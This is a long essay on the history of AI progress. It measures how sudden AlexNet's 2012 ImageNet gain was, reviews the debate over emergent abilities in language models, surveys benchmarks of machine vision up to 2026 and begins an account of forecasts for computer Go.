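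Traffic signs are flat, brightly coloured and designed to be easy to tell apart, so a sceptic could reasonably discount that victory. A result on Chinese handwriting was harder to dismiss. In February 2012, *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) described a network trained on 938,679 examples of 3,755 characters, which was more categories than the ImageNet contest had and nearly as many pictures. Every earlier method on this dataset had begun by extracting features, while the network worked from raw pixels. It cut the error from 10.01% to 6.5%, a reduction of about a third. Training it without GPUs would have taken over a year. A similar method had therefore produced a similar proportional gain at a similar scale eight months before the ImageNet result, although written characters lack the changing backgrounds, lighting and poses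 that make photographs difficult.

Cireşan and colleagues also cut the error on CIFAR-10, a dataset of real but tiny photographs, from 18.5% to 11.2% by averaging the outputs of eight networks.

The most direct sign came from Toronto in July 2012, when the dropout paper reported a record error rate of 42.4% on ImageNet's 2010 photographs. That year's contest was already open and would accept entries until 30 September, according to its timetable (ImageNet, 2012). *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* gives a top-1 error of 39.7% on the same photographs in its conference abstract and 37.5% in the final paper. The abstract's figure is presumably an earlier result that was never updated. If so, the Toronto group moved in several steps from roughly matching hand-designed features to beating them by eight points, and anyone who read the July paper could have seen the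 lead emerging about three months before the contest results.

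## How sudden the 2012 gain was

AlexNet cut the best top-5 error in the ImageNet contest by 9.4 percentage points in one year, after a gain of 2.4 points the year before. Luck in the choice of test pictures cannot explain its lead over the runner-up. Russakovsky and colleagues estimated with 99.9% confidence that AlexNet's error was between 16.0% and 16.8%, and the runner-up's between 25.7% and 26.7%. How sudden the gain was also depends on how fast the error was already falling. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop, has a method for measuring suddenness.

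### Counting in years of earlier progress

AI Impacts calls a gain above the earlier trend a discontinuity, and measures it by the number of years the old trend would have needed to catch up. The example in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* is a technology that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. A new invention takes it to 800. The extra 200 units are worth 100 years at the old rate, and five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. In symbols,

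$$D = \frac{x_{\text{new}} - x_{\text{last}}}{r} - t$$

where $r$ is the earlier gain per year and $t$ is the time since the last record. Because of the subtraction, a technology that stands still for a century and then returns to its trend in one leap has a discontinuity of zero.

The rate $r$ takes some judgement. The researchers look at the record up to that point, decide which stretch of it to use and whether it looks more like a straight line or an exponential, and then take the average rate between the first and last points of the stretch. They call a discontinuity substantial from ten years and large from a hundred. They call it robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point falls well outside any plausible continuation of it. They need at least two earlier points, and ImageNet had exactly two, the winning errors of 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. On raw error the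 sum is

$$\frac{25.8 - 16.4}{28.2 - 25.8} - 1 = \frac{9.4}{2.4} - 1 \approx 2.9 \text{ years}$$

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* also repeats the calculation with the logarithm of the error rate and with the reciprocal of the error rate, which is the number of pictures a program labels for each mistake.

| Scale | Gain, 2010 to 2011 | Gain, 2011 to 2012 | Ratio | Discontinuity |
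|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in percentage points | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 3 years |
| Natural logarithm of error | 0.089 | 0.453 | 5.1 | 4 years |
| Pictures per mistake | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6.7 | 6 years |

The results differ because steady progress means something different on each scale. On raw error, it means losing 2.4 points every year, which would have brought the error to zero in about eleven years and below zero after that. On the logarithm, it means removing about a twelfth of the remaining mistakes each year. On the reciprocal, it means that the number of pictures per mistake rises by a third of a picture each year, so the error falls more and more slowly. The three trends would have reached 16.4% in about 2015, 2016 and 2018, respectively.

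AI Impacts thought the logarithm and the reciprocal of the error rate were more plausible measures than the raw error rate, since cutting errors from 50% to 49% should be easier than cutting them from 2% to 1%. That seems right, so four to six years is the better estimate. Using the 15.3% entry, which had extra training data, would raise the range to roughly five to seven years.

### What a trend of two points can bear

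AI Impacts described the shape of the trend before AlexNet as "entirely ambiguous", and the estimated size of the jump depends heavily on which two earlier results are used to set the trend. The Xerox team came second in 2010 with an error of 33.6% and won in 2011 with 25.8%, an improvement of 7.8 points in a year. The 2010 winners, from NEC, did not enter the 2011 contest. Measured against the Xerox team's pace, AlexNet was between a few months and a year and a half ahead, depending on the scale used.

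The earlier trend could just as defensibly be the progress of hand-designed features from 2010 to 2012, when their best error was 26.2%. They improved by one point a year, which puts AlexNet 10 to 17 years ahead. The organisers also changed some of the test's categories again before the 2012 contest. Russakovsky and colleagues still considered the results comparable because the size of the task stayed the same, which is reasonable for a gap of nine points but less so for a gap of two. The figure of three to six years is a fair summary of very little data, and its margin of error is large.

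AlexNet still looks modest next to the leaps AI Impacts found elsewhere. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last substantially updated in 2020, covers 38 trends in areas such as ships, bridges, explosives and telecommunications. Twenty of the trends had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more. Ten events produced a robust discontinuity of more than a century:

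- Nuclear weapons were worth about 7,000 years of earlier progress in energy per weight of explosive.
- The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was worth 2,085 years in the speed of sending a short message across the ocean.
- The first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, was worth 351 years in the speed of carrying a military payload across.

The researchers had picked trends that they suspected had jumped, so such jumps are presumably rarer in technology as a whole. The only other AI trend in the collection, the strength of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018, had no discontinuity of more than ten years' progress.

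The comparison is rather unfair to AlexNet, though. On raw error, a program that made no mistakes in 2012 would have scored only 9.75 years, so no result could have reached AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. To reach it on the logarithm, AlexNet would have needed an error of 9.7%, and on the reciprocal 13.3%. Counting in years also makes jumps look larger in slow-moving fields. The record temperature for superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance, had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year before a new compound raised it by 140 years' worth of progress in 1987. A young contest in which the best score improves every year cannot easily produce a jump of that many years. A score of less than ten years therefore rules out a leap on the scale of the telegraph, but it doesn't show that vision researchers in 2012 should have expected the result.

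### A faster trend

The contest results after 2012 make it clearer what had happened. Those up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues, and the 2015 figure comes from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). All are for entries that used only the contest's own training pictures.

| Contest | Best top-5 error | Cut from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 9% |
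| 2012 | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 46% |

The gains of 2014 and 2015 each removed a larger share of the remaining errors than AlexNet's had. AlexNet thus started a much faster trend, in which the best error rate fell by about 40% a year until 2015. The winning error rate reached 2.25% in 2017, and the organisers then retired the classification contest.

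Someone who accepted the 2012 result but expected the old pace to resume would have predicted an error of 9% to 14% for 2015, depending on the scale, but the actual error was 3.6%. This mistake would have been proportionally larger than failing to predict AlexNet. AI Impacts' other cases include similar changes of pace. Airspeed records rose by 16 miles per hour a year until 1956, when a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, broke the record by a wide margin. After that they rose by 129 miles per hour a year. AI Impacts keeps the old trend after one surprising gain and switches to a faster one after two in a row. A forecaster following that rule would have switched after the 2013 contest.

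### Crossing the human range

Another way to measure suddenness is by how long machines took to pass through the human range, the span of scores from an untrained person to the best performers. A program can improve steadily for decades while still worse than everybody, and people may notice only when it starts to overtake them.

For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five people tried the contest's task without practice, on a web page Karpathy had built to measure human accuracy. Their accuracy ranged from 74% to 89%, with a median of 81% (an error of 19%). AlexNet was the first contest entry with a lower error than that median. AI Impacts dated the earliest attempt at image recognition to LeNet, in 1998 or earlier, so machines took more than 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person. They took another three years to pass the best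 trained person on record, whose error was 5.1%.

These figures are uncertain. The 14 years are a minimum, and counting from Papert's 1966 summer project gives 46. The five testers were the researchers and their friends, not a random sample, and they had no time limit, so their scores partly reflect patience. The 2011 winner, with an error of 25.8%, had already matched the weakest tester, while the strongest, at 11%, stayed ahead of every program until 2014. Depending on which tester represents the ordinary person, the crossing took between one and four years. On any of these estimates, machines spent much longer below the human range than they took to pass through it.

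The usual benchmark for human performance on ImageNet, an error rate of 5.1%, comes from one person. Russakovsky and colleagues showed their annotators a photograph beside a list of the 1,000 categories, each with 13 example pictures, and asked for up to five labels. The first annotator practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 from the test set, which would take 25 hours at the average pace of about one a minute. GoogLeNet, the winning program of 2014, had an error rate of 6.8% on the same 1,500 images. If the two were equally good, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in 45.

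A second annotator practised on only 100 images, labelled 258, and had an error of 12.0%. Nearly half of these mistakes came from failing to notice that the right category was on the list. On the 204 images that both people labelled, at least one was right 97.6% of the time, so a pair pooling their knowledge might have had an error as low as 2.4%. GoogLeNet's error on those images was 4.9%. Human error on this test could therefore be 12%, 5% or 2.4%, depending on how much people practise and whether they may work together.

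*Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, a February 2015 paper, reported an error of 4.94% and described this as the first published result to beat the human figure. The margin was 0.16 points, or two or three pictures in 1,500, but the human score is uncertain by about a point either way. The claim became secure only when the winning error fell to 3.6% later that year. Even then it applied to an odd skill, since the categories include 120 breeds of dog, which few people can tell apart. The paper also warned that its result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general.

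### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Sometimes a score leaps although nothing underneath it has. Suppose a task takes ten steps and earns credit only if all ten are right. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds with probability $p^{10}$:

| Accuracy per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
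| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Raising accuracy per step from 50% to 70% is real progress, but an observer who sees only the final score would think the program still couldn't do the task. A later rise from 90% to 99% then looks like a breakthrough. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) applies the same arithmetic to the length of task a language model can finish. A model with accuracy $p$ per step has an even chance of finishing a task of $\ln 0.5 / \ln p$ steps, which is about 7 steps at 90% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Real models depart from the formula because their accuracy changes over a long task and they can sometimes correct their own mistakes.

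This mechanism does not explain the 2012 result. Naming a photograph takes one answer, not a chain of them, and the contest averaged over 100,000 test pictures of very uneven difficulty, which smooths the score. But if the contest had given credit only for sets of ten pictures with no mistakes, the largest gain would have come in 2014, two years after AlexNet. The winners' scores would have been roughly 5% in 2011, 17% in 2012, 29% in 2013 and 50% in 2014.

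### The dispute over emergent abilities

Scoring rules became controversial with language models, programs that learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The loss on that prediction falls smoothly and predictably as the models grow, but their scores on particular tasks often did not improve in the same way. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Such a jump occurs as models within one family get larger, whereas AlexNet's occurred over time, as one method replaced another.

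"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" lists dozens of examples of sudden gains. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion adjustable numbers got almost no three-digit sums right, but the version with 13 billion did far better than chance. On MMLU, a set of 57 tests in subjects such as law and history, models with about 10 billion or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 billion or more did clearly better.

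"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" describes a case in which developers misjudged why a task was hard for their model. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected the model's design or its training objective, and proposed building a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change, simply by being larger.

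Wei and colleagues had themselves noticed that scoring might partly explain the jumps. On six of the tasks, the loss on the right answer was already improving in small models whose scores stayed near chance. They considered this an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which need no chain of correct steps.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made scoring the main explanation. If an answer has $L$ tokens and the model gets each one right with probability $p$, it matches the whole answer about $p^L$ of the time, while the expected number of wrong tokens is about $L(1-p)$. The first quantity shoots up late and the second changes steadily, although both describe the same outputs. The three researchers tested this in several ways:

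- They gave four sizes of GPT-3 two kinds of arithmetic problem. Counting wrong tokens turned the jump into a smooth improvement. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance under the strict rule, which a short test had been too coarse to detect.
- In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. Both are all-or-nothing.
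- They rescored Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated probabilities and what happened. The jumps they examined disappeared.
- They produced new jumps on purpose in image programs, for instance by counting a handwriting reader as successful only if it got several characters in a row right.

The evidence is strong for arithmetic and for the tasks that Schaeffer and colleagues could rescore. They claimed no more than that, and wrote that some abilities might still emerge abruptly. They had no access to several of the models in the original examples.

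Later work found jumps that remain under gentler scoring rules. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on MMLU and a similar Chinese test during training. Accuracy, the probability given to the right answer and the Brier score all began to improve at about the same point, when the general prediction loss fell below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, names tasks such as modular arithmetic and French–English translation that still jump under other measures. It also criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to look for emergence in BIG-Bench. The formula divides the total improvement by the size of a typical step, so four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get 8.5, too low to count as emergence despite the 70-point jump at the end.

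Chance in training also mattered. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers repeatedly trained models on addition from different random starting points. The results fell into two clusters, one good and one bad, even when scored on a continuous measure (the largest loss on any single token). A model of a given size may therefore learn a skill in one run and miss it in another, so a graph with one run per size can show a jump that is due to chance. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in small models on several continuous measures at once, including word length and vocabulary. These changes are hard to attribute to any one scoring rule.

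By 2026 few researchers defended either extreme. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a claimed jump persists under different metrics, test questions and prompts, and whether some mechanism inside the model explains it. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, and it is still unknown which ones reflect a real change inside the model.

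*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (June 2026) offers some direct evidence of such changes. The probability of the correct token rose sharply, both during training and across model sizes, while the overall loss fell smoothly. The researchers could bring out an ability before it appeared by itself by intervening on a handful of attention heads, the parts of a model that select which earlier words to use. The paper cites a hypothesis that would explain both patterns, in which a model learns many small skills, each abruptly and at its own time, and their sum looks smooth. If so, trend extrapolation can predict a model's average performance well but give little idea of when it will learn a particular task.

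## What vision researchers revised, and what stayed hard

The ImageNet organisers presented the 2012 results that October at a workshop in Florence, during a large European vision conference. ImageNet's agenda listed the SuperVision team last, with a 25-minute talk followed by half an hour of discussion. Fei-Fei Li had planned to stay home in California with her baby, but flew over when she saw AlexNet's score. According to Understanding AI, Krizhevsky spoke to a standing-room-only crowd. Li later wrote that most people in the field, herself included, had seen the neural network as "a dusty artifact encased in glass".

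Understanding AI also reports that Yann LeCun rose from the audience to declare the result "an unequivocal turning point" for computer vision. He was right, but he had a stake in the result because he had developed this kind of network himself. The people who had doubted neural networks had more to reconsider, and one talk did not convince them.

### The doubts after Florence

Jitendra Malik, one of the doubters, was in the audience. He recalled that the result impressed everyone and that the argument was about how general it was. People had three doubts:

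- AlexNet gave one label to a whole picture. It might not help with object detection, which means finding every object in a picture and drawing a box around each.
- The result might be fragile, so that other groups could not repeat it.
- Training might settle on a poor solution. Gradient descent only ever moves downhill from where it starts, so it can stop at a local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves but that may be much worse than the best one.

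These were sensible doubts, and people could test them. The test for detection came in November 2013, when Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, described a system called R-CNN. Malik was one of the four authors, so a leading sceptic helped to run the experiment. They used PASCAL VOC, a benchmark with 20 kinds of object on which progress had slowed to small gains between 2010 and 2012. R-CNN works in four steps:

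1. An existing program proposes about 2,000 regions of the photograph that might contain an object.
2. R-CNN stretches or squeezes each region into a square of 227 by 227 pixels and runs it through a copy of AlexNet, which turns it into 4,096 numbers.
3. A separate support vector machine for each kind of object scores those numbers.
4. Where boxes for the same kind of object overlap heavily, R-CNN keeps only the one with the highest score.

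PASCAL VOC had far too few labelled pictures to train a network of that size, so the group trained it first on ImageNet and then on regions from the detection photographs. The second stage added 8 points to the score. The table gives results on the 2010 photographs as average precision, which penalises both missed objects and false alarms.

| System | Birds | Cats | All 20 kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
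| Deformable part models, the popular older method | 13.1% | 27.0% | 33.4% |
| SIFT visual words, on the same regions as R-CNN | 15.3% | 46.1% | 35.1% |
| Best earlier system overall | 25.6% | 50.8% | 40.4% |
| R-CNN | 53.0% | 69.9% | 53.7% |

The fairest comparison is with the system that used SIFT visual words, because it used the same regions and differed mainly in its features. R-CNN's figures include a final adjustment to the edges of the boxes. Without that adjustment, R-CNN scored 50.2%, so replacing hand-designed features with learned ones added about 15 points.

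The doubters were still right that success would not carry over automatically. In the conference version of the paper, Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2014) cited another team that had trained a network to output box positions directly. That network scored 30.5% on the benchmark's 2007 photographs, compared with 33.7% for deformable part models and 58.5% for R-CNN. R-CNN did well partly because it kept two methods from older vision research, region proposals and support vector machines.

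The conference version also reported that removing 94% of the network's weights reduced detection accuracy only moderately. Nearly all of AlexNet's weights are in its fully connected layers, so the useful knowledge that carried over to the new task was mostly in the filters of the convolutional layers.

The group's work also helped with the second doubt by showing that other people could repeat the method, though they needed skill to get the most out of it. Their copy of AlexNet had a top-1 error only 2.2 points higher than the original's, which they put down to shortcuts in training. Most of the entries they compared themselves with in ImageNet's 2013 detection contest also used convolutional networks, but results varied widely, and R-CNN scored 31.4% while the next best system scored 24.3%.

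Many groups trained networks on many tasks and kept getting good solutions. After nearly five years, Malik found this compelling evidence against the third doubt, although he noted that a convincing theoretical proof was still missing. By then he also thought the fears about overfitting had been overblown. Researchers had found other ways to control it, and dropout, which had been almost essential to AlexNet, was no longer so crucial.

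### What the field gave up

Researchers abandoned a belief about method, that people must design a vision system by hand. In the epilogue to the reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, AlexNet's creators wrote that the field switched to deep networks "over the next year or two", which fits the contest entries of 2013. Researchers still designed the networks by hand and, for some years, also the way a detector selected which parts of an image to examine.

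Vision researchers also came to expect useful recognition sooner, though nobody can say by how many years, because hardly any of them had written down a date before 2012. Companies acted as if it had already arrived. Google bought the AlexNet team's new company for $44 million within months of the contest, and two years later photo websites were running similar networks on their users' pictures.

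People outside the field took longer to notice. In *Tasks*, a strip from the webcomic xkcd, which is popular with programmers, a man asks a programmer for an app that checks whether a photograph was taken in a national park. She says that will take a few hours. He then asks for the app to check whether the photograph shows a bird, and she replies, "I'll need a research team and five years." The caption calls this the difference between "the easy and the virtually impossible". The strip appeared on 24 September 2014, ten months after R-CNN had doubled the best score for finding birds. The strip's hover text retells the legend of Minsky's summer project and adds that half a century later "we're still working on it".

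Flickr, a photo-sharing site, replied within weeks by putting the app online. In *Introducing*, the post that announced it, Flickr explained that it already had the technology. Its vision team had spent about a year training a convolutional network to recognise more than 1,000 things. The network reduced each photograph to a short list of numbers, from which a thousand-odd simple classifiers each gave a yes or no for one kind of object or scene, such as birds. The fan site explain xkcd's page on the strip, *1425*, quotes Flickr as saying that the bird check "took us less than 5 years to build", though the company still called it a hard problem with room for improvement.

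In the 2014 xkcd strip "Tasks", a programmer asks for a research team and five years to build a check for whether a photo shows a bird. A punchline is weak evidence of what the public believed, but the joke depends on readers finding five years plausible. That would have been a fair estimate in 2009, since a team starting then would have had to wait until 2012 for AlexNet. By 2014, researchers had already done most of the work the programmer asked for. *XKCD 1425 (Tasks) turns ten years old today* (Willison, 2024) called the bird check "trivially easy" and named several ready-made ways to do it.

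Some specialists in 2014 were as pessimistic as the comic, with better reason, because they had a different task in mind. *Helping robots see the big picture* (Bohannon, 2014), a news article published in *Science* about two weeks after the strip, opens with the AI researcher D. Scott Phoenix ironically recommending a video of a robot making a sandwich as the state of the art in machine vision. The robot finally manages to pick up a slice of bread, then drops it on the toaster.

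### What an ImageNet score left out

By 2015 the best ImageNet error rate had fallen below the trained human annotator's 5.1%, and newspapers were reporting superhuman vision. For *Just how close are we to solving vision?*, Piekniewski (2016) filmed an ordinary street and an office corridor, then ran the films through a network of the type that had won the 2015 contest. The network often identified the gist of a scene, but many of its labels were absurd, even when its confidence was high. This was partly because it could only choose from a set list of labels, which had few words for things in a street. A few home videos are too small a sample to show how large the problem was.

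In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected a new set of test photographs for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Networks got 11 to 14 percentage points fewer of the new pictures right, a loss the team equated with about five years of progress. But the networks kept almost the same ranking, and those that had gained most on the old test gained even more on the new one. This was evidence against the common suspicion that years of tuning against the same test pictures had inflated the scores. Recht and his colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder, and that the networks did badly on slightly harder photographs.

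ObjectNet, a test set of 50,000 photographs, went further. Researchers had people photograph household objects in their own homes, with the angle, position and background assigned at random. A chair might be lying on its back in a bathroom. The objects were mostly centred and in full view, which should have made the task easier, but the models' accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet.

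Pinto and colleagues had predicted this sort of failure in 2008, when they showed that a crude model could do well on Caltech101 because people had framed the objects neatly. Their judgement about what benchmarks leave out still held after AlexNet, even though networks handled variation much better than the systems they had tested. CBMM's *Tutorial*, a lecture at an MIT centre that studies brains and machines, notes that standard datasets also omit objects that are too difficult, such as a crumpled shirt, which has no fixed shape.

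### Karpathy's photograph of the scales

On 22 October 2012, the same month as the Florence workshop, Karpathy (2012) wrote in *The state of Computer Vision and AI* that the field was "really, really far away" from its real goal. He based his argument on one photograph, which Eversberg (2024) describes in *Revisiting Karpathy's "State of Computer Vision and AI"*. It shows President Obama's trip director weighing himself in a university locker room in 2010 while Obama, standing behind him, presses a toe on the scales.

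A person sees the joke in half a second. Karpathy listed what a computer would need to know to see it:

- Some of the people are reflections in mirrors.
- A few white pixels are a set of scales, which the man's posture helps to identify.
- Obama's foot is on the scales, and pushing down makes them read too high.
- The man cannot see the foot, so the reading will surprise him, and people tend to be sensitive about their weight.
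- The onlookers are smiling because they expect his confusion.
- Presidents do not usually do this.

Karpathy thought that the programs of the day, which sorted pictures into categories or drew boxes on them, were far from being able to do this. He was right, and AlexNet didn't change that. He didn't predict when a program would succeed. In March 2023, more than ten years later, OpenAI introduced GPT-4, a language model that also accepts pictures, and showed it explaining why a photograph of a phone with a bulky monitor plug was funny. Karpathy, who was then working at OpenAI, said GPT-4 had solved his Obama picture too, but he worried that the training data might have included his own post or something based on it.

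Karpathy was less accurate about method. He doubted that more images, video and text, plus a better-tuned learning algorithm, would be enough, and suspected that a computer might need a body and years of experience in the world. GPT-4 had no body and learned mostly from text and pictures, by gradient descent. He deserves some credit for adding that getting the right data in the right form would be a central problem. People have written a lot about how scales work and how others feel about their weight, and a language model can learn from that text.

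One famous picture is a poor test, especially if a model may have read an explanation of it. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests the same kind of inference with 522 new questions about images and short videos. One question is why a person in a video stops running after a bus. Reviewers rejected about 85% of the questions annotators wrote, including any that a sharp close-up would answer, because those tested only eyesight. People got 93.1% right. The best of 25 models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6%, and only 6.6% when it could not see the images or videos. Its weakest area, at 46.1%, was social understanding, which covers people's intentions and beliefs and who has authority over whom, and which made up much of Karpathy's list.

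Guo and colleagues describe the gap as resistant to scaling, because extra thinking time and software tools for examining the picture helped only modestly. Scores have risen much more with newer models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, 5 and 5.5, released in that order, scored 23.5%, 30.5% and 44.6%. Karpathy's "really, really far" is therefore out of date, though models still miss about half of what an attentive adult would infer.

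### Machine vision at the end of 2026

Naming the main object in a photograph, the task AlexNet won at, is close to solved. Two models answered every identification question correctly in *Vision Evals* (2026), a test run by Roboflow, a company that sells vision software. Counting, judging positions and following lines are harder for models, and several research groups have built tests of these skills from questions that people find easy.

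For *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 2,876 questions that three people had all answered correctly, and removed those that models already handled well. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) contains puzzles that nobody can solve at a glance, such as following one rope through a tangle or counting the patches of cloth that match a template. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 elementary questions, more than half of them with pictures. *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time* (Agarwal, 2026) gives figures from Stanford University's annual AI report.

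| Skill | Test | Best model | Score | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting in ordinary pictures | Roboflow, November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 90.1% | not given |
| Counting, questions screened to be hard for models | Su and colleagues, November | GPT-6 Astra | 27.5% (one success in three tries is enough) | all correct, by design |
| Judging directions from another viewpoint, screened in the same way | Su and colleagues, November | GPT-6 Astra and Qwen 3.8 Max | 56.5% (same rule) | all correct, by design |
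| Reading clocks | Agarwal, April | GPT-5.4 | 50.6% | 90.1% |
| Tracing, counting and matching puzzles | Zhang and colleagues, July | GPT-5.5 | 10.6% | 96.1% |
| Elementary questions, with and without pictures | Kelly and colleagues, November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 90.8% |

The two counting scores differ by more than 60 points mainly because of how the researchers chose the pictures. Su and colleagues kept only questions that still gave models trouble, and they did not test the Gemini or Claude models. One of their pictures contains 106 rings of the same colour, and GPT-6 Astra's three answers were 56, 78 and 121. A score on such a set is a poor guide to how often a model miscounts the chairs in a room, and Roboflow's figure is a better one. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), another collection of questions meant to expose failures, falls between the two. None of the 38 models it covered in July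 got more than 60% on fine-grained tasks such as counting.

The scores also go out of date within months. When the clock test first appeared in 2025, the best model read 13.3% of the clocks correctly, according to The Decoder, and by the following April the best score was 50.6%. The models behind the April and July results in the table have since been replaced by their makers. In June, Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* reported that GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 could solve many picture problems that the best models of 2025 could not, but described their geometric reasoning as on a par with young children's. Five months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 84% on the line-tracing questions in the set by Su and colleagues, with three tries at each. Those pictures differ from the tangled ropes, so the comparison is only suggestive.

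Models improved just as quickly on Kelly and colleagues' exam. Its designers wrote the questions between May and July 2026 and kept only those that at least one leading model of the time got wrong at least once in four tries. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra was answering 97.8% correctly, compared with 90.8% for people on a sample of the same questions.

The designers were more interested in reliability. They wrote each question in four similar versions, and their main score counts a question only if a model gets all four right on four separate tries, or 16 correct answers in a row. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes were random, its accuracy of 97.8% would give a score of about $0.978^{16} \approx 70\%$. It scored 92.4%, because it tends to fail the same few questions every time and rarely misses the others. On the purely visual questions it scored 90.2% by this rule, while Claude Fable 5.2, a model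 of similar general ability, scored 62.4%.

About 73% of the wrong answers in the exam came from misperceiving the picture. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting (23%). These mistakes may not come from misperceiving individual objects. *Diagnosing the Reference Gap* (2026) reports that when Claude Opus 4.7 was tested on pictures of simple shapes, most of its counting errors did not come from missing or misreading single shapes.

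Thinking for longer has helped models greatly in mathematics but helps little on visual tasks. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its score for getting all 16 answers right rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, and from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones.

The exam's results also resemble Moravec's paradox. Models failed most often on kinds of question that included some of those people found easiest, such as counting objects and reading text in pictures. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Across 19 kinds of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. But some model had already failed every candidate question, so this is the sort of hand-picked sample that Narayanan objected to, and it cannot show that what is easier for people is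 generally harder for models.

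## Go and the forecast of another decade

Go players and programmers, unlike most vision researchers, often put dates on their forecasts, and a match against a champion gives a clear result to check them against. Go is an ancient Chinese board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, a London AI company owned by Google, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of modern times.

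DeepMind's paper on the first match described the win as a feat "previously believed to be at least a decade away". Some experts believed that, but others had expected success much sooner.

### Why Go seemed harder than chess

By the 1990s, chess programmers had a recipe that worked. The program lists its possible moves, the replies to each and the replies to those, which makes a branching tree, and then scores the positions at the ends of the branches. With $b$ legal moves per turn and $d$ turns in a game, the full tree has about $b^d$ lines of play. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, the paper that introduced AlphaGo, give $b$ as about 35 and $d$ as about 80 for chess, against 250 and 150 for Go:

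$$35^{80} \approx 10^{124}, \qquad 250^{150} \approx 10^{360}$$

No computer can search the full game tree of chess or Go. A chess program stops early and estimates who is ahead, and a rough estimate is easy because a queen is worth more than a pawn. In *Go-bot, go*, Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) considered the lack of any such estimate in Go a bigger problem than the number of moves. Go stones are all alike, and a stone's worth depends on whether the opponent will eventually capture it, which may depend on stones all over the board. (This Schaeffer is Jonathan Schaeffer of the University of Alberta, not the Schaeffer who studied emergent abilities.)

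From about 2005, programmers avoided the problem by using Monte Carlo tree search. The program plays out thousands of random games from a position and counts the wins. If random play after move A leads to a win 73% of the time, and after move B only 54%, A is probably better. The program explores promising moves more deeply and needs little information beyond the rules. By 2014 the leading program, Crazy Stone, had beaten a top professional when given a four-stone head start, which put it at the level of a very strong amateur.

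### Forecasts from a hundred years to five

Piet Hut, an astrophysicist in Princeton and a keen Go player, made the most pessimistic forecast. In 1997, after a computer beat the world chess champion, he told a New York Times writer that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer". He pointed out that a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program within a few months. This was a fair description of the programs of 1997, but not evidence of how fast they would improve. In the writer's follow-up article, which Deccan Herald reprinted in 2016, Hut says he was "way off, clearly".

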